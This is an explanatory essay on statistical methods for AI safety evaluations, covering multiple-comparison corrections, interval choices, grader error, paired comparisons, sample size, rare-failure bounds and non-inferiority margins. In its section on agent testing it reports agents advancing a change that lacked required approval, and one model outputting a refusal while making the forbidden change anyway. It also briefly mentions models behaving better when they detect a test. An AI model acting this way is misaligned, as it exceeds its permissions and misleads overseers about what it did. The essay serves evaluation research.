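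If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test, a developer that tests ten equally unsafe versions on separate sets of requests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Ordinary releases don't need a shared correction, because a regression in March is no less serious if the developer also tests a model in June. But with four releases a year and ten metrics, the developer should expect about two significant differences a year by chance, about half of which will look like regressions.

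Splitting results into subgroups quickly increases the number of comparisons. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) tested whether three models answer differently depending on the user's name, across nine areas of advice and several metrics. The largest differences were in advice about employment. GPT-4o mini was more positive towards users whose names suggest high social status, while Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards those with low-status names. The models may really differ, but with several metrics for each of the 27 combinations of model and area, some results would also be significant by chance. Abeliuk and colleagues corrected within each comparison of word use but not across areas, models and metrics, and they rightly call the wider pattern descriptive.

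Reasonable people can disagree about which comparisons belong in a family. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a sycophancy benchmark, reports its results for three families. One of its two main findings, about the effect of position, is significant when the family has one main test for each model and each source of error, but not when it includes every comparison in the paper. The paper adopts the narrower family, arguing that the wider one penalises it for repeating a test and gives minor checks the same weight as its main claims. This is a good argument, but anyone who wanted to keep the finding could make it too, so the developer should name the family in its plan.

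Even when a correction is registered, the family of tests it covers can be unclear. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a Holm correction, but its original analysis code omitted it. An earlier revision then applied the correction to 16 tests, although the registration suggested a family of about five. The registration also didn't specify whether a hypothesis tested on two datasets counted as one test or two. None of this changed the paper's verdicts on its registered hypotheses. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by listing every test in the family by name.

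Mytsyk and colleagues put all 166 of their tests in one family, reasoning that the false discovery rate is a property of everything a paper reports. This prevents them from choosing convenient groups, but a larger family isn't always stricter under Benjamini-Hochberg. If the developer added ten easy metrics with tiny p-values to the ten above, the limit for the metric with a p-value of 0.03 would rise from 0.020 to 0.035, and that metric would count as a finding. The whole list would still have an expected error rate of at most 5%, but the doubtful findings could be mostly among the metrics that matter.

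### The case against adjustment

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected routine correction in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that it rests on the assumption that chance is the default explanation for everything in the data, whereas scientists assume that nature has regularities to find. Correction reduces false positives only by increasing false negatives, and it discourages researchers from following leads that might turn out to be wrong. Oddly, it also weakens the evidence that the new model gives more help with fraud just because the developer also tested requests about drugs.

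Rothman's argument is strong when the aim is to find hazards, because missing a hazard is usually worse than running a second test. It is weaker when a developer chooses which result to announce. Testing other areas doesn't change the evidence about fraud, but it does change why readers are hearing about fraud. If the developer had planned to report whichever area improved most, a p-value of 0.03 for that area would be unremarkable. Chance is also a more plausible default explanation for differences between two successive versions of a model than for many findings in epidemiology, because the versions may behave almost identically on most metrics.

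Publishing all ten results without correction would answer much of this objection, because readers could then make their own adjustment, but it wouldn't help people who see only the headline. The largest effect would still be exaggerated after a correction, because p-value corrections don't change the effect estimates. Ackerman and colleagues note that their software corrects the p-values but not the effect sizes.

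Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose changing the estimates instead. They fit one hierarchical model to all the groups, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. In the simplest version,

> adjusted estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (observed − average)

where s is the standard error of a group's result and τ is how much the true values vary between groups. Noisy results move a long way towards the average and precise ones barely move.

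In the running example, each subject area has 50 requests. Suppose the new model complies with nine fraud requests and its predecessor with two, a difference of 14 percentage points with a standard error of about 6. Suppose also that the average difference across the ten areas is zero and that the true differences vary by about 3 points.

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
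| No correction | 14 points | 2 to 26 |
| Bonferroni | 14 points | −3 to 31 |
| Hierarchical model | 2.8 points | −2.5 to 8 |

The Bonferroni correction leaves the estimate unchanged and widens the interval. The hierarchical model attributes most of the 14 points to chance and gives a narrower interval because it also uses data from the other nine areas. Gelman and colleagues argue that this gain in precision is largest when the groups vary little, which is also when false positives are the greatest concern.

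Bayesian statistics alone doesn't provide this benefit. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that it is "still unclear" how to handle many separate Bayesian comparisons, and uses a hierarchical model for that reason. UK AISI's HiBayES, released in 2025, provides software for fitting such models to AI evaluations, including agent tests with few items.

A hierarchical model works well for ten subject areas measured in the same way. It is harder to justify for ten different metrics, because an average of the compliance rate, the severity of answers and the refusal rate has no clear meaning. The developer also has to estimate τ from only ten areas, so the prior assumptions can strongly affect the result. With a τ of 12 points instead of 3, the estimate for fraud would be 11 points.

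The greatest danger of a hierarchical model in safety work is that it treats no area as special. If a change in training damaged only the AI model's handling of fraud, the damage would look like chance because the other nine areas were unchanged, and an estimate of 2.8 points would be far too small. Evaluators can estimate the most dangerous areas separately, use a statistical model that allows for occasional extreme values, or collect more data. With 500 fraud requests for each AI model, the standard error would fall to about 1.9 points, and the hierarchical model would shrink a 14-point difference to about 10 points instead of 2.8.

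## How precisely a limited number of items measures a rate

The standard errors used so far come from one formula. If a model complies with a share p of n unrelated requests, the standard error is

> √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 500 requests, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.34 percentage points, using the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of requests. Halving that error would take 2,000 requests in total. Confidence intervals built on this formula can be badly inaccurate when the sample is small or the behaviour is rare. The formula also counts ten rewordings of one request as ten separate requests and assumes that every grade is correct.

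### Four ways to calculate the interval

The normal interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. It can be inaccurate because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true rate.

The Wilson interval contains every rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of r, with the standard error calculated at r itself. Solving for the two ends gives

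> [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, the lower end of the interval is the true rate at which 50 or more harmful answers would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true rate at which 50 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, then after h harmful answers to n items, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and n − h + 1. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of that distribution at each end. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

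| Interval | 50 harmful in 500 | 2 harmful in 20 | 1 harmful in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.4% to 12.6% | −3% to 23% | −0.2% to 0.6% |
| Wilson | 7.7% to 12.9% | 3% to 30% | 0.04% to 1.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.5% to 13.0% | 1% to 32% | 0.005% to 1.1% |
| Bayesian, equal prior | 7.7% to 12.9% | 3% to 30% | 0.05% to 1.1% |

For 50 in 500 the choice hardly matters. With 20 requests, or with one harmful answer, the normal interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. More importantly for safety, its upper end is too low. One harmful answer in 500 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and the normal interval stops at 0.6%. (With no harmful answers it shrinks to a single point at zero, a case that the next section covers.)

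### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

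A shortfall of 2.5 points with 100 items isn't alarming, but this simulation favors two of the methods. The normal interval does best when the true rate is far from 0% and 100%, as most of the simulated rates were. The simulation also drew the true rates from exactly the distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

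Arawjo's simulations for the evalstats package are closer to safety testing because they use twelve fixed rates, including 2% and 5%. Averaged over those rates, the normal interval contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval's average coverage stayed at about 95% across sample sizes. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, coverage was 91% for the Wilson interval and 81% for the Bayesian interval with an equal prior.

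The normal interval fails so badly because it has zero width when no answers are harmful. If the true rate is 2% and the developer sends 15 requests, there is a 74% chance of this happening. The interval then runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate.

Wilson is therefore a good default for a single rate. Clopper-Pearson makes sense when coverage must be guaranteed to be at least 95% whatever the true rate is, for example when a regulator sets a limit. There is little reason to use the normal interval for a rate, since the others take one line of code and run almost instantly.

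### These requests, or requests like these

A result can vary because the developer might have drawn other requests, and also because the model might have answered the same requests differently. At a rate of 10%, the variance of a single graded answer is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose that 0.06 of this comes from differences between requests and 0.03 from differences between runs of the same request. With n requests and k runs of each, the squared standard error is

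> 0.06 / n + 0.03 / (n × k)

If the developer only wants to know the rate on these particular 500 requests, the first term drops out.

| Design | Standard error for these requests | Standard error for requests like these |
|---|---|---|
| 500 requests, one run each | 0.77 points | 1.34 points |
| 500 requests, ten runs each | 0.24 points | 1.12 points |
| 5,000 requests, one run each | 0.24 points | 0.42 points |

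Running each of 500 requests ten times, rather than once, barely improves the estimate of the rate for requests in general, whereas using those 5,000 runs on 5,000 different requests makes the estimate much more precise.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues name these two targets in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error, based on a simple average over questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

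For most safety claims, generalized accuracy is the better target, because attackers are unlikely to send exactly the 500 requests in the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the claim covers only the listed items, as when a developer promises to block 40 known jailbreaks.

Keller and colleagues also recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. Adapted to harmful requests, a simple version is

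> log-odds that model m complies with request i = a(m) + d(i)

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Here a(m) is how readily the model complies in general, and d(i) is how easily the request gets a harmful answer. The method treats the d(i) as random draws from a bell curve, estimates their spread, and uses it to calculate the average rate over all such requests. When Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the estimates were close to the simple averages and the intervals were narrower.

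The gain in precision depends on the extra assumptions. A bell curve may describe exam questions well but fit a safety test poorly, because a model may refuse most requests every time and comply with a few every time. Arawjo adds that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples, and that AI 800-3 analyses only right-or-wrong data. An evaluator with 100 requests and two models will often do better with a simple interval.

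Even then, separating the two kinds of variation can be informative. According to NIST, the tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models tended to get each table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same fallacy problem varied more. The estimated difficulties can also expose faulty questions. In a science benchmark, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models, which might mean that some of the writers' labels are wrong.

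A mixed model is also a simple way to avoid counting repeated runs as new evidence. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes two safety-related benchmarks, sends the same prompts repeatedly under different settings, such as with and without search. Its mixed model gives each prompt its own random term, so twenty answers to one prompt don't count as much as answers to twenty different prompts.

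### What a single run per request misses

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how reliable a single run is by sending 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models. Each prompt ran 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and an AI grader labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. The average was 24.9%, which falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal.

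For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single runs with the majority label from all 20 and found that they matched 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. A single run matched the majority of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.

These figures come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The comparison also slightly overstates how often a single run agrees with the majority, because that run is one of the 20 (or five) that determine the majority. The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen rated 89% of those prompts as unstable, compared with 22% of prompts about hacking, so a test set about weapons might give steadier results.

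A 7.5% mismatch doesn't mean that the overall compliance rate is off by 7.5 points, because a single run draws unusually bad answers to some prompts and unusually good ones to others, and these errors cancel on average. The majority label can be a worse measure of the rate than a single run. If a model has a 10% chance of complying with each of 500 requests, running each request once will give a rate of about 10%. The majority over 20 runs will almost always be a refusal, giving a rate of zero even though users can easily get the model to misbehave.

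The developer therefore needs repeated runs to support claims about individual requests, to support claims about attackers who retry, and to learn whether the same requests fail each time. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, explains that engineers can look for the cause in tasks that an agent always fails, but have no such starting point when it fails different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. For estimating an overall rate, new requests are a better use of the same budget, as the table above shows.

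### Related requests count for less

Safety datasets often contain many versions of the same request. Suppose the developer wrote 50 templates and produced ten variants of each by changing the wording or the name of a chemical. If the model complies with one variant, it will probably comply with others. The design effect measures how much this inflates the squared standard error:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

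where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 500 prompts are worth 500 / 3.7, or about 135 unrelated ones. At an observed rate of 10%, the Wilson interval widens from 7.7%–12.9% to about 6.0%–16.2%.

Adding more variants of each template hardly helps. With 20 variants per template, the developer would have 1,000 prompts, which would measure the rate about as precisely as 149 independent prompts. More variants could never raise that number above 50 / 0.3, or about 167. Ten new templates with ten variants each would add the equivalent of 27 independent prompts.

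Removing prompts with nearly identical wording can still leave many similar prompts in a test set. Larsen removed such prompts from AdvBench and kept 491 of the 520, although Golchin and Wetter, using a broader measure of similarity, had flagged nearly half of them.

If the evaluator knows which items belong together, it can calculate a clustered standard error, as Miller recommends. This calculation adds the product of the differences from the average rate for each pair of items in the same cluster, so the standard error is larger when those items tend to succeed or fail together. However, in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the resulting intervals were still too narrow when there were few items. Among the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

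In the running example, the developer deliberately chose ten subject areas and took 50 requests from each, so differences between the areas add no sampling error to a claim about those ten. For a claim about harmful requests in every possible area, the developer would have only ten clusters, and the interval would have to be much wider.

### When the grader is wrong

If the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, a true rate of 10% becomes

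> 0.9 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 11.7%

This is tolerable in a comparison if the grader makes the same errors for both models. But suppose the new model explains its refusals at length, which leads the grader to flag 6% of its harmless answers instead of 3%. Its measured rate is then 14.4%, although both models comply with 10% of requests. The developer will find a statistically significant difference about 25% of the time with 500 requests per model, and about 98% of the time with 5,000.

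Arawjo shows this with real data. Six AI graders scored 860 essays by students of English on four topics. Trained human raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the AI graders' average scores did (p = 0.0002), even though the graders' agreement with the human scores met the usual standard for "substantial". In simulations with 1-to-5 scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on common scales, which most researchers would consider excellent. Graders can agree closely with humans overall and still have a small bias towards one group, which is enough to produce a significant result in a large sample.

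The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the answers and to use their labels to correct the result. Arawjo uses a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The AI grader scores all 500 answers and flags 42 of them, or 8.4%.
2. People label 100 of the 500, chosen at random. They agree with the grader except on three answers, which they consider harmful and the grader missed.
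3. The estimated error is three in 100, so the corrected rate is 8.4% + 3%, or 11.4%.
4. The standard error includes the uncertainty about the correction and comes to about 2.1 points.

The human labels alone would have given a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the imperfect grader still helped. How much it helps depends on its squared correlation with the human labels. According to Arawjo, with a squared correlation of 0.4, adding the grader gives about the same precision as having one and a half times as many human labels, while below 0.2 the grader is hardly worth using.

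Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which is too few for many safety tests. If 10% of answers are harmful and the grader misses one in five of them, a random sample of 30 answers has a 55% chance of containing none of the missed ones, and the grader would then look perfect. The developer needs several hundred labels, or a sample that includes more of the suspicious answers and gives each of them less weight to compensate.

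### Comparing two models on the same requests

In the running example, the new model complied with 42 of 500 requests and its predecessor with 58. The earlier interval for the difference, −6.9 to +0.5 points, treated the two sets of answers as independent. But both models received the same requests, so the developer can compare their answers one request at a time. Suppose the results were as follows:

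| | Predecessor complied | Predecessor refused |
|---|---|---|
| New model complied | 30 | 12 |
| New model refused | 28 | 430 |

Both models gave a harmful answer to 30 of the requests and neither did to 430, so those requests don't favour either model. On the other 40, only one model gave a harmful answer, and these split 12 to 28. If the models were equally safe, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven under that assumption. The mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends, gives a p-value of about 0.012, compared with 0.09 without pairing.

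The standard error of the difference, with b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, is

> √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 1.26 points instead of 1.89. The gain comes from the overlap. If the models' failures had been unrelated, only about five requests would have got a harmful answer from both. The disagreements would have numbered about 90, and pairing would have gained nothing.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend calculating the interval with a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the two models. Arawjo found in tests that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, and prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one to the count of each kind of disagreement and two to the number of items before applying the formula. Here the Bonett-Price interval runs from −5.7 to −0.7 points. In Arawjo's simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian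 method but detected real differences slightly less often (20% of the time against 24%).

The paired interval lies entirely below zero, so the developer could say that compliance has fallen if it used the paired method, but not if it used the independent one. The evaluation plan should therefore also specify which method will be used. Readers shouldn't judge a comparison by whether two models' separate intervals overlap. The Wilson intervals here, 6.3% to 11.2% and 9.1% to 14.7%, clearly overlap even though the difference is significant.

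Outsiders can do a paired analysis if they have the result for every request. If a system card gives only the two overall rates, they have to use the weaker test. If the requests are too dangerous to publish, the developer could still release the four counts in the table.

### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose the predecessor complies with 10% of requests, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. For two independent sets of answers, the number of requests per model is

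> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 0.05 level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 10% and 13%, the variances sum to 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031, and the result is about 1,770 requests. Because the difference is squared, detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many requests.

| Requests per model | Chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13% | Smallest rise from 10% detected 80% of the time |
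|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | to about 25% |
| 500 | 32% | to about 16% |
| 1,770 | 80% | to 13% |

Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With so few prompts, a developer will usually miss a rise of three percentage points. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. In an appendix, they find that key results of a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive if the paper had used only public datasets.

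Pairing reduces the number of requests needed. If the two models disagree on 8% of requests, as in the example above, about 700 requests sent to both models are enough. Using related requests increases the number. With a design effect of 3.7 and no pairing, the developer would need about 6,500 requests per model. Correcting for several metrics raises the number further.

Researchers use small samples partly because some tests take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, a widely used automated attack, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for every prompt at its default settings. They accept small subsets for quick experiments but want the full dataset for headline claims. There is less excuse for small samples in tests of whether a model refuses harmless requests, which need only one answer per prompt. The same is true of the developer's 500 plain requests, which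 take very little computation to run, though writing good new ones costs money.

A developer that can't run 1,770 requests can still report a useful result, such as "We could have detected a rise to 16%, but did not find one."

### When the test measures the wrong thing

Some critics think this precision is irrelevant. Beyer and colleagues, who themselves want uncertainty estimates, describe popular datasets as repetitive and unrealistic, made up mostly of short, single-turn requests in English. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* objects that an average counts every failure equally, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. An interval of 7.7% to 12.9% doesn't show how the model handles a long conversation in another language, and the decimal places may lead readers to trust the test more than they should.

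The objection is right that once the sampling error is small, money is better spent on making the test more realistic. Suppose the test measures a 10% rate of harmful answers, but real attackers would get them 20% of the time. Going from 500 to 5,000 requests of the same kind would reduce the typical total error only from 10.1 percentage points to 10.0. The developer would learn far more from a few hundred realistic conversations.

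A developer needs error bars to find out whether its test measures the wrong thing. Suppose the developer translates 50 requests into French and gets seven harmful answers, or 14%, compared with 10% in English. The Wilson interval for the French rate runs from 7% to 26%, so the model may be no less safe in French, or it may be more than twice as likely to comply with a harmful request. To detect a real difference between 10% and 14% with 80% power, the developer would need about 1,030 requests in each language, or fewer if it compares each request with its own translation. A better metric needs error bars too. If the developer counts only the failures that do irreversible damage, the events become rarer, and the uncertainty from a small sample is even larger relative to their rate.

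## Showing that a dangerous behaviour is rare or absent

Suppose that none of the new model's 500 answers contains usable instructions for a chemical weapon. The developer can't conclude from this that the model never gives such instructions, because a model that gave them once in every 1,000 runs on average would still have about a 61% chance of giving none in 500. As with a finding of "no significant difference", a clean record is evidence of safety only if the test would probably have detected a problem large enough to matter.

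### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each run, its chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The developer can look for the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

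| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A bound of 0.6% still allows 6,000 harmful answers per million requests of this kind.

A model has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing a test that permits no failures. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the model's true rate is half that. In 30,000 runs it will fail 1.5 times on average, so it has only a 22% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000. The developer could permit one failure instead, but would need about 47,000 runs to support the same limit. The developer has to choose between these designs in advance, because adding 17,000 runs after seeing a failure would be optional stopping.

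### What the rule assumes

The 0.6% bound holds only if the runs are independent. If the 500 requests are ten variants of each of 50 templates, as in the previous section, the bound is between 0.6% and about 6%, depending on how strongly the variants are correlated. The developer can't estimate that correlation from 500 identical results, so it has to use other data or assume the variants are fully correlated.

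The test requests also have to be a random sample of those the claim covers. Suppose 1% of harmful requests in real use come late in long conversations, but the test contains only single questions. The model could fail on all of that 1%, raising the bound for real use to about 1.6%. If the model behaves better because it detects the test, extra runs don't help.

A grader that catches 80% of harmful answers raises the bound from 0.6% to 0.75%. This small correction assumes that the grader misses answers at random. If it never flags harmful instructions written as computer code, the bound doesn't cover them. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will also raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 runs, and people have to check each one before the developer can report that it found no harmful answers.

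Attackers search for requests that work. Suppose one request in 10,000 reliably gets a harmful answer. An ordinary user will almost never send it, but an attacker who tries 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of finding it, and can then reuse or publish it. The developer therefore needs evidence from people who search for such requests. If ten skilled testers each spend a week and find nothing, that counts as ten independent observations, however many requests they sent. The upper bound is then 26%, meaning that up to about a quarter of similar testers might succeed in a week.

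### What a single run misses

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often a single run of an agent would miss damage that the agent sometimes causes. Nine models worked on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer service and IT databases, usually 8 to 32 times per task. In one task, the agent was told to reopen an incident and advance a change that needed a board's approval, which nobody had given. The correct response was to reopen the incident but not advance the change. Every run started from a fresh copy of the database, which kept the runs independent, and software compared the whole database before and after each run.

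No model caused damage in every run of any task. During development, 13 pairs of model and task produced damage at least once, but a single run of one of these pairs would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in five of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and it takes 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

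The 80% average is probably too low because it includes only pairs that caused damage in at least one of eight runs. Eight of the 13 pairs did so exactly once. A pair that causes damage in 2% of runs has an 85% chance of causing none in eight runs, so the average would usually leave it out.

Khurdi fixed criteria for four claims before testing three held-out models, which had played no part in designing the tasks:

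| Claim | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damage varies from run to run | On at least two models, a task's damage rate is clearly between 5% and 95% | Met, on exactly two models |
| One run usually misses the damage | Average miss rate above 50%, over at least eight pairs | 57.5%, but over only five pairs |
| No task fails every time | No pair causes damage in every run, with at least eight damaging runs in total | Met, with 42 damaging runs |
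| Agents disguise damage as refusal | This is the most common form of damage for at least one large model | Not met |

The last claim had been the author's favourite, and the paper openly reports that it failed. It also reports that the plan failed to specify how to weight the pairs. Weighting them by their number of damaging runs gives a miss rate of 49.4%, just under the threshold. Two sets of held-out runs had more errors than the plan allowed, and Khurdi kept them instead of rerunning them.

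The title is true of these tasks but not necessarily of others. None of the five held-out pairs failed every time, so the 95% upper bound on the share of damage-producing pairs that always fail is 45%. (This uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the approximation 3/n would give 60%.) The tasks were also designed to provoke intermittent damage, so the study doesn't show how common such damage is in ordinary work.

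If an agent runs a task 30 times without causing damage, we can be 95% confident that its damage rate on that task is below about 10%. After 300 such runs, the bound falls to 1%. A single run gives a bound of 95%, which is worthless. Khurdi's conclusion that testing before release can't certify an agent therefore goes too far.

The grading errors are more worrying because extra runs wouldn't fix them. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B output a refusal but made the forbidden change anyway. A grader that read only the transcript would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The benchmark's automatic checks passed 18 of the 20 runs in which the held-out models caused damage on this task, because the checks covered only the fields named in the task.

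### Showing that a model is no worse

To claim that a new model is no worse than its predecessor, the developer needs to set a margin, the largest worsening that would be acceptable. A non-inferiority test checks whether the evidence rules out a worsening as large as the margin. An equivalence test, usually carried out as two one-sided tests, checks whether the evidence rules out a difference that large in either direction. Equivalence tests are useful for checking that a compressed copy of a model behaves like the original. Non-inferiority tests are better suited to release decisions, because it is not a problem if the new model is safer.

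The developer can run a non-inferiority test by checking whether the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference is below the margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points and independent answers, some possible results are:

| Harmful answers, new model and predecessor | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | No worse than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 58 of 500 | −3.2 (−6.9 to +0.5) | No | Yes |
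| 5 and 5 of 50 | 0 (−11.8 to +11.8) | No | Not shown |
| 1,100 and 1,000 of 10,000 | +1.0 (+0.15 to +1.85) | Yes, worse | Yes |

The first two results are both "not significant", but only the first supports a claim of safety. In the third, the new model is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin, so the developer should publish the estimate along with the verdict.

Smaller margins require more test requests. If both models comply with 10% of requests, the developer needs about 3,500 requests per model for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 14,000 with a 1-point margin. With 500 requests per model, the margin would have to be about 5 points for the same chance of passing. Sending both models the same requests reduces the number needed.

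A developer that chose the equivalence margin after seeing the confidence interval could always make it wide enough to pass. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want evaluators to follow any non-significant result with an equivalence test, using policy-relevant bounds set in advance. They also propose that national AI safety institutes review the plans for uplift studies before data collection.

The margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, so statisticians shouldn't set it, and neither should the developer alone. If attackers send 100,000 such requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 2,000 additional harmful answers a month. A regulator or an independent safety institute, advised by people who know the threat, is better placed to decide whether that is tolerable. The developer can then say what testing to that margin would cost.

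Whoever sets the margin should also choose a fixed reference model. If each release may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last, five releases could raise the compliance rate from 10% to 20% without failing a test. Comparing every release with the same reference model prevents this. For rare harms, the margin should probably be a ratio or a very small absolute number, since adding 2 points to a rate of 0.1% multiplies it by 21.

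### A laboratory trial with no significant difference

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used non-pathogenic materials and kept the tasks separate.

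The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The one-sided p-value for a benefit from the models was 0.76.

The researchers registered the trial before participants began, and registered a detailed analysis plan during the trial. That plan replaced the original statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when there are few successes. After the trial, they also lowered the amount of virus that one task required, because they had given participants too little material. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have known which group either change would favour.

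The interval for the difference follows from the Wilson intervals for the two rates, which run from 2.0% to 12.6% with models and from 2.8% to 14.5% without. Newcombe's method combines the distances from each rate to the relevant end of its interval:

> upper end = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.8²) = +6.9 points

> lower end = −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9 points

This matches the interval in the paper. The paper also gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates, from 0.24 to 2.62. Whether the trial excludes a given effect can depend on which interval the reader uses:

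| Possible effect of the models | Excluded as a difference? | Excluded as a ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| Success doubles, from 6.6% to 13.2% | No | No |
| The gain that experts and forecasters predicted, from 12% to 27% | Yes (15 points) | No (2.25 times) |
| The gain assumed in planning the trial, from 18.8% to 40.4% | Yes (21.6 points) | No (2.1 times) |
| A fivefold rise, from 6.6% to 33% | Yes | Yes |

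The trial therefore gives good evidence against a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of the smallest effect of concern, but it can't exclude a doubling. It was also designed to show a benefit and had no non-inferiority margin, so anyone who now calls the remaining uncertainty acceptable is choosing the margin after seeing the result.

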